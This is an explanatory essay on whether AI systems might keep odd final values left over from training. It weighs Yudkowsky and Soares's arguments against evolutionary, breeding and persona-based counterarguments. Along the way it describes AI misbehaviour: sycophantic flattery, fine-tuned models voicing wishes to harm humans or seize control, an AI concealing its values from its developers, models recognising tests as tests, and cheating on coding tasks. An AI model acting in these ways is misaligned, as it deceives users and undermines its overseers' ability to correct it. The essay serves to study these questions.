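# Could AI systems keep odd final values left over from their training?

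## What the question asks

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could come to want strange things for their own sake, left over from its training. One well-known version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would wipe humanity out. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a chapter of the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them humanlike, and name two. It cares about a kind of symmetry that isn't particularly human, and it wants code to use memory elegantly. An instinct of the second sort once helped with some other goal, which the AI has since outgrown, and gradient descent,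 the method that trains neural networks, built the instinct into the AI.

The chapter is mainly about curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human curiosity leads people to find things out that may later prove useful, and that a mind could achieve the same thing by estimating how valuable a piece of information is likely to be. The AI with 200 wants is their example of a mind that works only by prediction and planning. It adds its wants up into a single score and takes whichever action has the highest expected score. If the action turns out badly, the AI corrects its beliefs and feels nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could persuade it to adopt happiness, because any resources it used on being happy would no longer be available for symmetry and memory-efficient code.

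They offer all this as an illustration and say they are not predicting that the first superintelligence will work like this. Their case does not depend on symmetry or memory in particular. But they say in a footnote that they do expect the preferences of real AIs to be very complicated and only loosely related to the aims of training. The same idea appears in the book's story about a fictional AI, Sable, which picks up in training a tendency never to waste a scarce resource. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, another page of the supplement, describes such tendencies as the seeds of weird and unintended preferences.

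The memory preference is the more useful of the two examples because, unlike the symmetry preference, it comes with an account of how it arose, which someone could check.

### How a model comes by its tendencies

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers start out random. Gradient descent then repeats one operation many times over: it measures the model's error on a batch of examples, works out how the error would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. In symbols,

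new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error.

No term in that formula represents a goal. Training strengthens whatever machinery inside the model lowers the error on the current examples, regardless of what that machinery is "for".

Developers apply the method in stages. The largest companies publish little about theirs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text, then on a smaller amount of mathematics, code and long documents. This took about 47 of the 56 days of the whole process, on up to 1,024 graphics chips. The result is a base model, which continues documents but is not yet an assistant.

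In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the model learns to imitate example answers. For Olmo 3, these included synthetic answers with long passages of reasoning. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the grader may be a set of automatic tests. If those tests fail any program that exceeds a memory limit, the model might become frugal with memory.

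Each stage starts from the parameters that the last one left, which is what matters most for this question. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe such a chain for another fully open model and have released a copy of the model from the end of every major stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the older OLMo 2, lists the same sequence: fine-tuning begins from the end of the extended pretraining, preference tuning from the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the preference-tuned one. Developers sometimes repeat stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that the makers of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned it, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on the best outputs of that stage, and then returned to reinforcement learning. A quirk from the first round of reinforcement learning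 could thus appear in the examples used for the second round of fine-tuning.

### Means and ends

A terminal value, or final value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You pocket the car keys so you can open the car and drive to the supermarket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and you take the keys out of your pocket. You still want chocolate, but you no longer want the keys because they won't help you get it.

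The essay also gives a small formal model. An agent assigns a utility U to each outcome O, and a probability to each outcome given each action A. The expected utility of an action is

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes,

and the agent takes the action for which this is highest. Say that your sister has pneumonia, and that her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, you give her the penicillin. Terminal values sit in U. Penicillin appears only in the probabilities, so that someone who came to believe that it causes pneumonia would withhold it without any change of values.

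The memory example works the same way (the numbers are invented). Suppose an AI assigns utility 1 to a program that passes its tests and 0 to one that fails. Under a tight memory limit, a frugal program passes with probability 0.9 and a lavish one with probability 0.3, so the AI writes frugal programs. When the limit is lifted, lavish programs, which are simpler, pass with probability 0.95, while frugal ones still pass with probability 0.9. The AI switches to lavish programs because its frugality was only instrumental. A second AI has the same utilities plus an extra 0.1 for frugality itself. It behaves like the first while the limit holds. Once the limit is gone, a frugal program gives it an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and a lavish one 0.95, so it keeps saving memory, and five more of every hundred programs fail than if it had switched.

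The two behave alike under the limit, so they earn identical scores there, and those scores don't lead gradient descent to favour either. The same point applies well beyond memory. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that systems that behave very similarly in training can produce radically different results once in use, depending on the motives behind their behaviour.

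Researchers cannot look up a real model's final values in a table of utilities, and there may be nothing inside the model that corresponds to such a table. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek warn in *Terminal Value*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry, that the concept does not usefully apply to all AIs and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. For now, most of the evidence has to come from how models behave.

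### Tics, habits, preferences and terminal values

Suppose a model was trained under a memory limit that no longer applies, and someone reports that the model "likes" memory-efficient code. The report could mean at least four things.

The phrase "odd final value" could describe a verbal tic. For example, a model might call its programs memory-efficient whether or not they are, without writing them any differently.

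Or it could describe a habit, a learned tendency to act a certain way in certain contexts, whether or not the system wants anything by it. Underlying the habit would be what *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) calls a "cognitive pattern", a computation within the AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can switch on. The paper's example is a circuit that makes a robot grab trash when trash appears near the centre of its view. A similar circuit might make a model reuse storage whenever a prompt looks like a programming contest, without the model representing memory as a good thing to save.

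A model has a stable preference for the frugal program if it chooses that program across different wordings, programming languages and settings, and will give something up to get it. The preference may still be a means to something else, for instance if the model expects frugal programs to please users. It is a terminal value only if it remains when the model has no such further reason for it.

The behaviour to expect in each case differs, and the table adds a live instrumental goal for comparison.

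| What the model has | Memory is plentiful | Saving memory costs correct answers | The usual way of saving memory is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tic | Talks of efficiency; the code varies | Same talk; the code suits the task | Same talk |
| Habit | Saves memory where the prompt resembles training | May save it anyway, until the context changes | Gives up, or repeats the blocked method |
| Instrumental goal | Stops saving | Stops, unless saving still brings a larger benefit | Finds another way only while there is a benefit |
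| Stable preference | Saves across many contexts | Accepts some loss | Looks for another way |
| Terminal value | Saves, even on learning that nobody gains by it | Accepts some loss, with no further benefit in view | Looks for another way, and may seek out new occasions |

If an AI system saves memory even when memory is plentiful, this is evidence that it isn't doing so as a means to some other goal, but a mere habit would produce the same behavior. Saving memory even when this harms the task is better evidence of a final value, though a rigid enough habit would do that too, much as people keep typing an old password after changing it. The evidence is stronger if the system finds another way to keep memory use low when the first is blocked, because it is then behaving as if low memory use were its goal.

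The model's beliefs also matter, because a model that suspects a hidden memory limit, or a grader that prefers economy, has an instrumental reason to be frugal whatever the experimenter has told it. To show that frugality is a terminal value, an experimenter would have to remove its benefit and also convince the model that the benefit is gone. Mallen and Shlegeris call a cognitive pattern a "motivation" if it votes for actions that it believes will lead to some result, which can be as minor as a closing bracket after an opening one. Many motivations in this sense would not ordinarily be called final values.

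### Three steps, and four views of them

For a model to end up like the AI with the taste for elegant memory use, a habit has to form, persist after it stops being useful, and become something the model values for its own sake. Each step could fail even if the earlier ones succeed, and each needs a different experiment.

A limit imposed in training does not necessarily give a model a final value. A memory limit might produce a general leaning towards frugality, but it might equally produce tricks for particular kinds of problem, or a readiness to look for a stated limit and obey it. One could test this by training a model under a memory limit and then giving it unfamiliar tasks without one.

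Whether the habit persists depends on later training, which keeps changing the same parameters. An experimenter can remove the limit, continue training, and measure at intervals how much of the habit is left. Training should tend to weaken the habit if frugal programs give fewer correct answers, because programs that use more resources would then score higher. If frugality doesn't reduce the score, the habit might last a long time.

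The last step is the hardest to test, and it is also where people dispute the concept itself. Humans offer a rough precedent. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek point out that friendship, curiosity, aesthetic pleasure and much else served our ancestors' genetic fitness, and that people now want them for their own sake. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow, in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, that an AI that began with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation if it could. A leftover drive would presumably survive such a revision if the AI cared about what the drive aims at, or about having the drive, and not only about the function it used to serve.

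*An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal ...*, a short post, raises a more radical doubt. Evolution rarely changes the genes for chlorophyll, and one can predict much about a plant by treating its other genes as means of supporting those. But no gene is really terminal. Some simply came early, and so much now depends on them that they are hard to replace. If values are like this, a preference gradually becomes an end as other parts of the system come to rely on it, and it makes little sense to ask exactly when frugality stopped being a means.

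Four broad views of the outcome compete.

- **Leftover values.** Many different sets of drives produce the same behaviour in training, so that, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, an AI trained to paint a barn red may really want smooth arm movements or bright colours, and would pursue these if it became much smarter.
- **Personas.** Models learn in pretraining to simulate the characters found in human text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain what the model does; this is the "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic.
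- **Reward-seeking.** Training on varied tasks favours a system that works out what the grader will reward and does that, because a motive so closely tied to reward pays off even on new tasks for which the system has no ready-made taste.
- **Habits only.** Training carves context-bound patterns into a model, and nothing obliges these to add up to final values, a view which draws on Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and on the vocabulary that Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends.

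These views soon lead to different predictions about the model that saves memory. If it is a reward-seeker, it should stop saving memory when it learns that doing so is no longer rewarded. If it has only habits, it may go on saving memory for years without wanting to. If it is a persona, it would save memory roughly as some human programmers do, and would probably give a programmer's reasons. Only the view of Yudkowsky and Soares implies that we should expect a taste for low memory use that no human programmer would share.

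## The case that leftover instincts become alien values

Yudkowsky and Soares give most of their reasons for expecting odd values in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue informally there, moving back and forth between animals and machines. Put in order, and with a premise added from a companion page, *Human Values Are Contingent*, the argument runs roughly like this:

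1. Gradient descent strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves a model's behaviour at the moment, whether or not the developers had that mechanism in mind.
2. Simple drives are easier to reach than long-range planning, so a system on its way to superintelligence probably passes through a stage in which it has many shallow drives.
3. These drives aim at proxies, features that went together with success in training.
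4. A more capable system has more options, and some of them satisfy the proxy while missing the target.
5. Many different sets of drives would do equally well in training, and few of those sets are human.

If this argument is right, a superintelligence trained this way would pursue things that look pointless to people and care little about what people value.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the stage of shallow drives "fairly likely" and describe it as only one example of how matters could get complicated. Even if gradient descent produced only coherent planners, they say, the training data would still be ambiguous about which goal the planner should have. The argument therefore could do without premise 2, but it needs an assumption missing from the list, which is that the mature system keeps its early drives and treats them as ends. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to inherit them, though an AI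 might instead replace them on reflection.

### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Squirrels bury nuts while food is plentiful and eat them in winter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a squirrel knows that hoarding helps to spread its genes, or even that hoarding will provide food later. A squirrel that hoarded as part of a plan to have offspring would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and some grasp of how they connect. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they had brains capable of such planning. Mutations gave squirrels slightly different inclinations. Those with an urge to hide nuts starved less often, so the urge spread.

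The squirrel's urge to hide nuts works, though not especially well. In the handful of studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels lost more than 70 percent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where most of them were. A squirrel with a plan would presumably choose places it could remember. Beavers have a similar weakness. They plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

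The human sweet tooth differs from the squirrel example because humans later became clever enough to plan. In the ancestral environment, sweet foods tended to be nutritious, and better-nourished people tended to have more children. Genes that linked the taste of sugar to an existing reward system could evolve easily. Genes for wanting nutrition itself would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods promote it, and a link from that knowledge to appetite. People therefore inherited a liking for sweetness, which was a proxy for nutrition, itself a proxy for reproduction.

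An invented example shows how the proxy and the target can diverge. Suppose a forager can choose between honey (sweetness 8, nourishment 8), berries (5 and 5) and leaves (1 and 2). Someone who wants sweetness and someone who wants nourishment will rank these foods identically, so natural selection favors neither. If a fizzy drink with sweetness 10 and nourishment 1 is added, the first person will choose the drink and the second will choose the honey, although neither person's desires have changed. The first person might choose the drink even knowing what it does to the body. Intelligence widens the gap between sweetness and nourishment here, because inventing the drink takes some intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that people sometimes override their cravings because of what they know about nutrition.

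Yudkowsky and Soares's example from AI is flattery, which training often reinforced in language models. They suggest that if engineers could install a goal such as really helping people, a model might praise users only when it expected the praise to do some good. Instead, models seem to have ended up with something like a basic impulse to flatter, which does harm when the user is on the edge of psychosis.

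Models' tendency to flatter users is decent evidence that they pick up proxies, but much weaker evidence for alien values. Training rewarded flattery itself, so the result isn't very surprising. Each of the rival views can explain it too: a reward-seeker would flatter to win approval, a persona might resemble the many people-pleasers in human text, and a habit of flattering would look the same from outside. It also isn't clear that the tendency is left over from anything, since users still approve of it. And because flattery is a very human vice, it does little to show that AIs will have tastes no human shares.

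### Why the drives would not be human

The argument that few of the possible drives are human rests mostly on how human kindness arose. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about empathy. Early hominids needed to predict one another, for instance to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but each hominid had a brain much like everyone else's, so it could pretend to be the other person and see what it thought. Pretending to be someone else also makes people feel some of what that person feels, which is why they wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. On their account, a good deal of human sympathy came from this effect.

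Gradient descent can't take the same shortcut, because a language model has no toes or pain signals and doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it could reuse to imagine what people feel. It has to learn about humans from scratch, as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the mistake of expecting empathy in an AI to expecting blood in a robot arm. Human arms need blood because of how bodies grow, but a metal arm can bend without it. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only one alien species in a hundred cares about outsiders, and they think kindness is even less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI than among aliens.

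A third page, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, makes a related argument about friendship and honesty, based on storage space. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The instructions for building a brain had to fit in that space. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a compact way to achieve this. A full guide to when lying is safe would have taken up too much space. A large language model has far more. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. A model that large could learn case by case when to look friendly, without being friendly.

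This argument also weakens the squirrel example, because an urge to hoard is a compact solution, just as real friendship is. If a model has room for thousands of narrow rules about when to reuse storage, it has less need of a general fondness for saving memory. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves guess that Llama was mostly a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns, though with much overlap and some deeper structure, and they add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. So the extra room makes a model less likely to develop either human kindness or a taste for elegant memory use, and suggests that it would have a great many habits instead.

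### Instincts that outlast their use

Biologists use the term "relaxed selection" for the weakening or disappearance of a pressure that maintained a trait. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence from natural populations, including traits that have persisted after the pressure was gone. For example, the ground squirrels around Lake Tahoe live without predatory snakes, and probably have for about 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake as a predator and throw sand at it.

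Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about 3 million years and have lost the instinct. *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System* (Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings, 1990) compared laboratory-born Arctic squirrels with California squirrels from snake country that had never met a snake. Each squirrel spent ten minutes with a gopher snake, either above ground or in an artificial burrow. It also met a rat, which moved slowly inside an opaque nylon bag in the above-ground tests. The California squirrels waved their tails as a warning only at the snake, and in the burrow they harassed the snake more than twice as much as the rat. The Arctic squirrels made many of the same movements but treated the snake and the rat alike. Above ground, they also came closer to the snake and were struck more often as a result.

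Other cases in the review range from near-complete persistence to very quick loss.

| Animal | Pressure that disappeared | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Village weaverbird | Cuckoos that lay eggs in its nest | Egg colours became less distinctive; the ability to recognise foreign eggs stayed intact |
| An asexual bushcricket | Finding mates by sound | The hearing organ shrank, but the insect still hears, perhaps to avoid bats |
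| Cave form of the Mexican tetra, a fish | Any use for eyes | The eyes start to develop and then degenerate |
| Water flea | Some of the fish that ate it | It stopped avoiding light at the smell of fish, within about 10 years |
| A freshwater worm | Cadmium pollution | Resistance to cadmium fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations |

Lahti and colleagues explain the differences mainly by how much keeping a trait reduces the animal's fitness. A useless trait should decay quickly if it reduces fitness a lot. If it has no effect on fitness, it should decay slowly, as harmful mutations that selection no longer removes pile up. It may not decay at all if it shares genes or brain circuits with something the animal still needs. They expect behaviour to outlast anatomy, partly because an animal that never meets a snake never performs its snake defences, which leaves selection little to act on. Weaverbirds,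 ground squirrels, sticklebacks and some lizards fit this pattern. But they also warn that biologists seldom know a trait's effects on fitness, or how long the selection pressure has been gone, well enough to test the predictions about speed.

A habit that lowers a model's score in training is like a trait that makes an organism less fit. Such a habit might still persist if later training never triggers it, because gradient descent mostly changes the parts of the model that affect its output on the current examples. It can still damage unused parts by accident when the same parameters serve several purposes.

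Relaxed selection supports the claim that leftover instincts can persist, but only under certain conditions. It does not support the further claim that those instincts become final values. The Tahoe squirrel throws sand at a snake in front of it, but nobody has shown that it would go out of its way to reduce the number of snakes in the world, which is the kind of thing a final value would lead it to do.

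### What evolution shapes and what gradient descent shapes

Many critics think the book relies far too heavily on evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the book, argues that the book's central thesis rests on an analogy and not on evidence. The analogy is that nobody could have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail, so nobody can predict what a powerful AI will do. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, a character called Simplicia asks why anyone would expect to judge the problem by comparing it with biology, when aligning AI must surely depend on the details of how AI works. The usual defence is that evolution is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence by blind search, so it would be odd to ignore the result. This is a fair reason to look at evolution, but it doesn't settle how much we can conclude from it.

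The most detailed objection comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023). *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* mainly argues against a different idea, that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead as human ones once did, but Pope applies the same reasoning to values. Evolution acts on genes, which set up the brain's learning rules and rewards, and the brain then does the learning. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the gene pool shifts once. When people die, what their brains learned is lost, except for the fraction that culture passes on. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that do the model's thinking.

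Pope rejects the usual account of the sweet tooth, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and their behaviour went wrong once they lived among supermarkets. He replies that nobody alive today trained on the savannah. A modern child starts learning afresh, grows up near a freezer, tries ice cream, and finds it rewarding. Ancestral and modern humans differ because they are separate training runs on different data. The worry about AI concerns a single trained system that meets new situations, so the human case doesn't show how far such a system will stray. Pope compares evolution to a car company that fitted landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars hold no lesson for other carmakers. He expects that rewarding an action in some circumstances mostly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances.

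Pope is right about the two levels, and people who worry more than he does have granted the point. Steven Byrnes, answering the question *natural selection vs gradient descent* on the forum LessWrong, agrees that evolution is mostly designing an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. But the analogy can be moved down a level, so that the genes stand for the developers, who choose the rewards, and childhood stands for training. Adults still end up devoted to football clubs, astrology and video games, none of which helped their ancestors survive. This version also offers a closer parallel to the AI that saves memory: a person who grew up poor and still can't throw away an empty jar, decades after money stopped being tight. That parallel is milder, though, because a fondness for jars is odd but hardly alien.

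Pope's account also fits the sweet tooth better than it fits the squirrels. The California squirrels that Goldthwaite and colleagues tested had no experience of snakes, so no reward in their own lives could have taught them to tell a snake from a rat. Natural selection had evidently built this specific ability into them through the genes that guide brain growth. For instincts like this, evolution and gradient descent differ less than Pope suggests.

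He stresses that death erases what a person has learned. This makes leftovers more likely in models than in people. An ancestor's acquired taste for a particular berry died with the ancestor, but a model carries its parameters from one stage of training to the next, so its acquired tastes can persist.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, but argue that the differences make matters worse, since natural selection at least favoured simple solutions such as real friendship. As the argument about storage space showed, this reply supports only their claim that AI values won't be human, and leaves unclear why an AI would have lasting values at all.

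### Knowing what people value

Early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the success of an individual's genes, counting copies in relatives. Natural selection therefore had no simple way to favour people who wanted it. Language models, by contrast, learn from human text what kindness and honesty are, and what tends to be good for people, before any training with rewards. Developers can then try to connect a model's motives to concepts it already has.

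This is a more serious problem for the argument than it may look, because the squirrel story depends on instinct coming before understanding. Squirrels had to hoard before they could understand winter, but present-day models come to understand winter, hunger and memory limits in pretraining, before most of their reinforcement learning. A model that already knows what a memory limit is could learn to stay within one without first developing a blind urge to save memory. A system that learned everything by trial and error from a random start would fit the squirrel story much better, but few developers now build their most capable models that way.

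Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can understand a value without caring about it. They write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people say, or become friendly to imitate friends. Training also may not select the right concept, even if the model has it. The model has one concept of what really helps the user and another of what makes the user say that it helped, and much of the training data fits both. The evidence that models flatter users suggests that training can select the second.

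That is a good answer to anyone who thinks knowing human values is enough, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI values will be alien. An AI that wants approval instead of the user's welfare confuses two closely related human concepts, as a person easily could. If most errors are like this, the typical leftover preference would be a distorted version of something human, such as wanting code to *look* well tested. A preference for a symmetry that no human cares about would need another explanation, perhaps a drive that formed in pretraining and was unrelated to any human concept, or one that formed because a grader scored a feature nobody had a name for.

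### Breeding instead of natural selection

Selective breeding seems a closer biological comparison for AI training than evolution in the wild. Breeders have particular traits in mind and control the conditions in which the animals live. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the comparison at length in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones. They count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this standard AI is thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4's makers decided what to build next, and the model didn't produce its successor by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations.

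Dog breeding shows what such control can achieve. Over many generations, breeders have favoured meek and obedient animals, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This has produced nearly the opposite of what unguided selection usually produces. Gradient descent should work even better, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while training adjusts all the parameters after every batch of examples. If the comparison holds, models should turn out roughly as their developers intend, perhaps with some oddities.

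Boudry and Friederich don't think this makes AI safe, since a military could select for lethality, much as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. They also consider the possibility that an AI would work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them, but they reply that this seems to assume the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That may be a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an AI needn't be selfish to have a reason to hide what it wants. Suppose it wants only symmetrical objects. If its developers found out and removed that desire, there would be fewer symmetrical objects, so it has a reason to hide the desire. Boudry and Friederich set aside the general form of this argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, as outside the scope of their paper.

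Breeding has a more basic limit, which Darwin had already noticed. "Man can act only on external and visible characters", he wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. If two dogs are equally gentle, one out of affection and the other because it expects food, a breeder who selects for gentleness will breed from both. A breeder also has little reason to breed out a trait that does no harm in the kennel.

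Developers can test a model in far more situations than a breeder could arrange for a dog, and retrain it if they don't like the results. This should expose many of the cases where the proxy and the target diverge. But it may not expose the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most, where the AI really could overrule its makers. Developers can only simulate that power in a test, and a capable model may realise it isn't real.

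### The premises without evolution

Without the squirrel analogy, the claim that gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score still holds, because it follows from how the method works. But the idea that the easiest mechanism will usually be a crude drive becomes less plausible, and it needs separate evidence for a model already trained on much of the internet.

The claim that AI systems go through a stage of shallow drives is weakened most. It was inferred from animals that had to act before they could understand, and language models mostly acquire their understanding first. But the argument about proxies doesn't depend on that stage. Training covers only some situations, and if two things always occur together in those situations, a system gets the same score for pursuing either. The point about new options still holds for similar reasons. It is close to a matter of logic that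 a system that wants the proxy will prefer a new option offering more of the proxy and less of the target, unless something else it wants outweighs that.

The last premise really makes two claims. That many sets of drives would do equally well in training is hard to dispute. That the result will therefore probably not be human doesn't follow from it, because training doesn't pick from the possible sets at random. For any set of drives D that fits the training perfectly,

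P(D | training) = w(D) / Σ w(D′), summed over all the sets D′ that fit,

where w(D) stands for how readily training reaches D. Take 1,000 sets that fit equally well, of which 10 are human-like (these numbers are invented as well). If training reaches all of them equally readily, the chance of a human-like result is 1 percent. If learning from human text makes each human-like set a thousand times easier to reach, the chance is 10,000 / 10,990, or about 91 percent. Simply counting the possibilities can't tell us which of these figures is nearer the truth.

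Even without an appeal to evolution, there is a good case that AI systems will pick up preferences their developers didn't intend, and that some of these will show only when the systems have new options. The case that those preferences will be *alien* depends almost entirely on the model's weights, and so on how training on several trillion words of human writing shapes the model before reward training begins.

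## The case that models take a human-like character from human text

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to expect alien values, the most likely reason is that pretraining makes human-like drives far easier for later training to reach. Marks and colleagues argue roughly this in their persona selection model. To predict text well, a model has to keep track of the people who write it and the people they write about. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a base model has to predict what David would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model had him give a lukewarm reference. The characters a model learns to simulate this way include real people, fictional ones, and the robots and chatbots that people have written about.

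Marks and colleagues treat later training, in which the model writes the Assistant's lines in dialogues with users, as evidence about who the Assistant is. After pretraining, the model in effect has a probability for each character that the Assistant might turn out to be. A training example, consisting of a prompt x and a reply y, raises the probability of the characters who would have replied that way:

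P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character).

In an example with invented numbers, the Assistant could be one of three characters: an honest and competent programmer (90 percent), a careless one (9 percent) or a malicious one (1 percent). In the training example, the Assistant slips a security hole into a user's program without being asked. The honest programmer would do this one time in 1,000, the careless programmer one time in 20, and the malicious programmer half the time. After this example, the probabilities are about 9, 43 and 48 percent. A second example like it raises the probability of the malicious programmer to 92 percent.

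The examples contain no mention of hurting anyone, but a malicious programmer does other malicious things, so the model should behave badly elsewhere too. On the persona view, this is how a narrow reward can change the whole character. The persona view also implies that the model's values should stay within the human range, because training mostly picks among characters the model can already simulate and refines the one it picks. Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from "unpredictable alien drives".

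They qualify the model by allowing that later training can teach new skills, that the Assistant may differ from one context to another, and that something other than the Assistant may drive part of what an AI system does.

### Insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. In each training example, the user described a task and supplied an incomplete program, and the reply completed it with a few lines that contained a vulnerability. In one example, the user was building an app for remote medical appointments, and the reply decoded patients' insurance details with a function whose documentation has a large red box warning against using it on untrusted data. Marks and colleagues estimate that about a sixth of the examples add an unrequested command that gives everyone on the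 computer full access to a file.

The fine-tuned models occasionally expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues say that broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare in such models, though more common than before the fine-tuning. Real training therefore changes a model much less than the arithmetic above suggests, and Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only an update of probabilities.

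In a variant of the experiment, the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, and training on the same replies no longer makes the model broadly malicious. The formula accounts for this, since all three programmers would write insecure code on request and the example favours none of them. The model is evidently changed by what the code implies about whoever wrote it, rather than by the insecure code itself. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states.

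One critic, in the online discussion of the persona selection model, objects that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean well, so the theory would also have seemed to succeed if the models had stayed friendly. Marks and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are too blatant to look like ordinary mistakes, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common. The bird-name result also supports their reply, because it is hard to see how old-fashioned names could suggest the present day. Still, the critic has a fair point that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than explanations of known results.

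### Rewarding good traits

An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to such a prediction. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) drew on emergent misalignment and the persona selection model to ask whether good behaviour would spread as bad behaviour had. They had a language model write realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields from health to law. Each came with criteria for a good reply. They replaced 5 percent of the data in a reinforcement learning run with these conversations, and gave a comparison model the same amount of training on standard data alone.

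The researchers also varied the conversations and what they rewarded.

| Conversations in the 5 percent | What the grader rewarded | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve fields | Good traits | Better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average |
| Health only | Good traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them unrelated to health |
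| All except health and science | Good traits | Better across ten evaluations of health and mental health |
| All twelve fields | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of ten evaluations |

The most striking result came from the health-only run, where the added data contained only conversations about health. Its score on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. The helpfulness run shows that the conversations alone had little effect, so the spread beyond health depended on rewarding good traits.

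Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for more mundane explanations. The model they trained refused more often than the comparison model (23.9 percent of the time on the alignment evaluations, against 13.2 percent), which could explain its better scores. But where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have only learned to behave well when a question looked like a test. On 16 evaluations built from real users' data, it did better on 14, by an average of 3.6 points. That gain is smaller than the overall 9.1 points, so this explanation may account for some of the effect, though probably not all of it.

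The results favour the persona view over the view that training only instils narrow habits. They don't show that a single good or bad character governs everything a model does. Across OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107. The graders also rewarded traits that have names in English, in conversations written by a language model. It is encouraging that human traits spread when graders reward them, but a memory limit doesn't reward any human trait.

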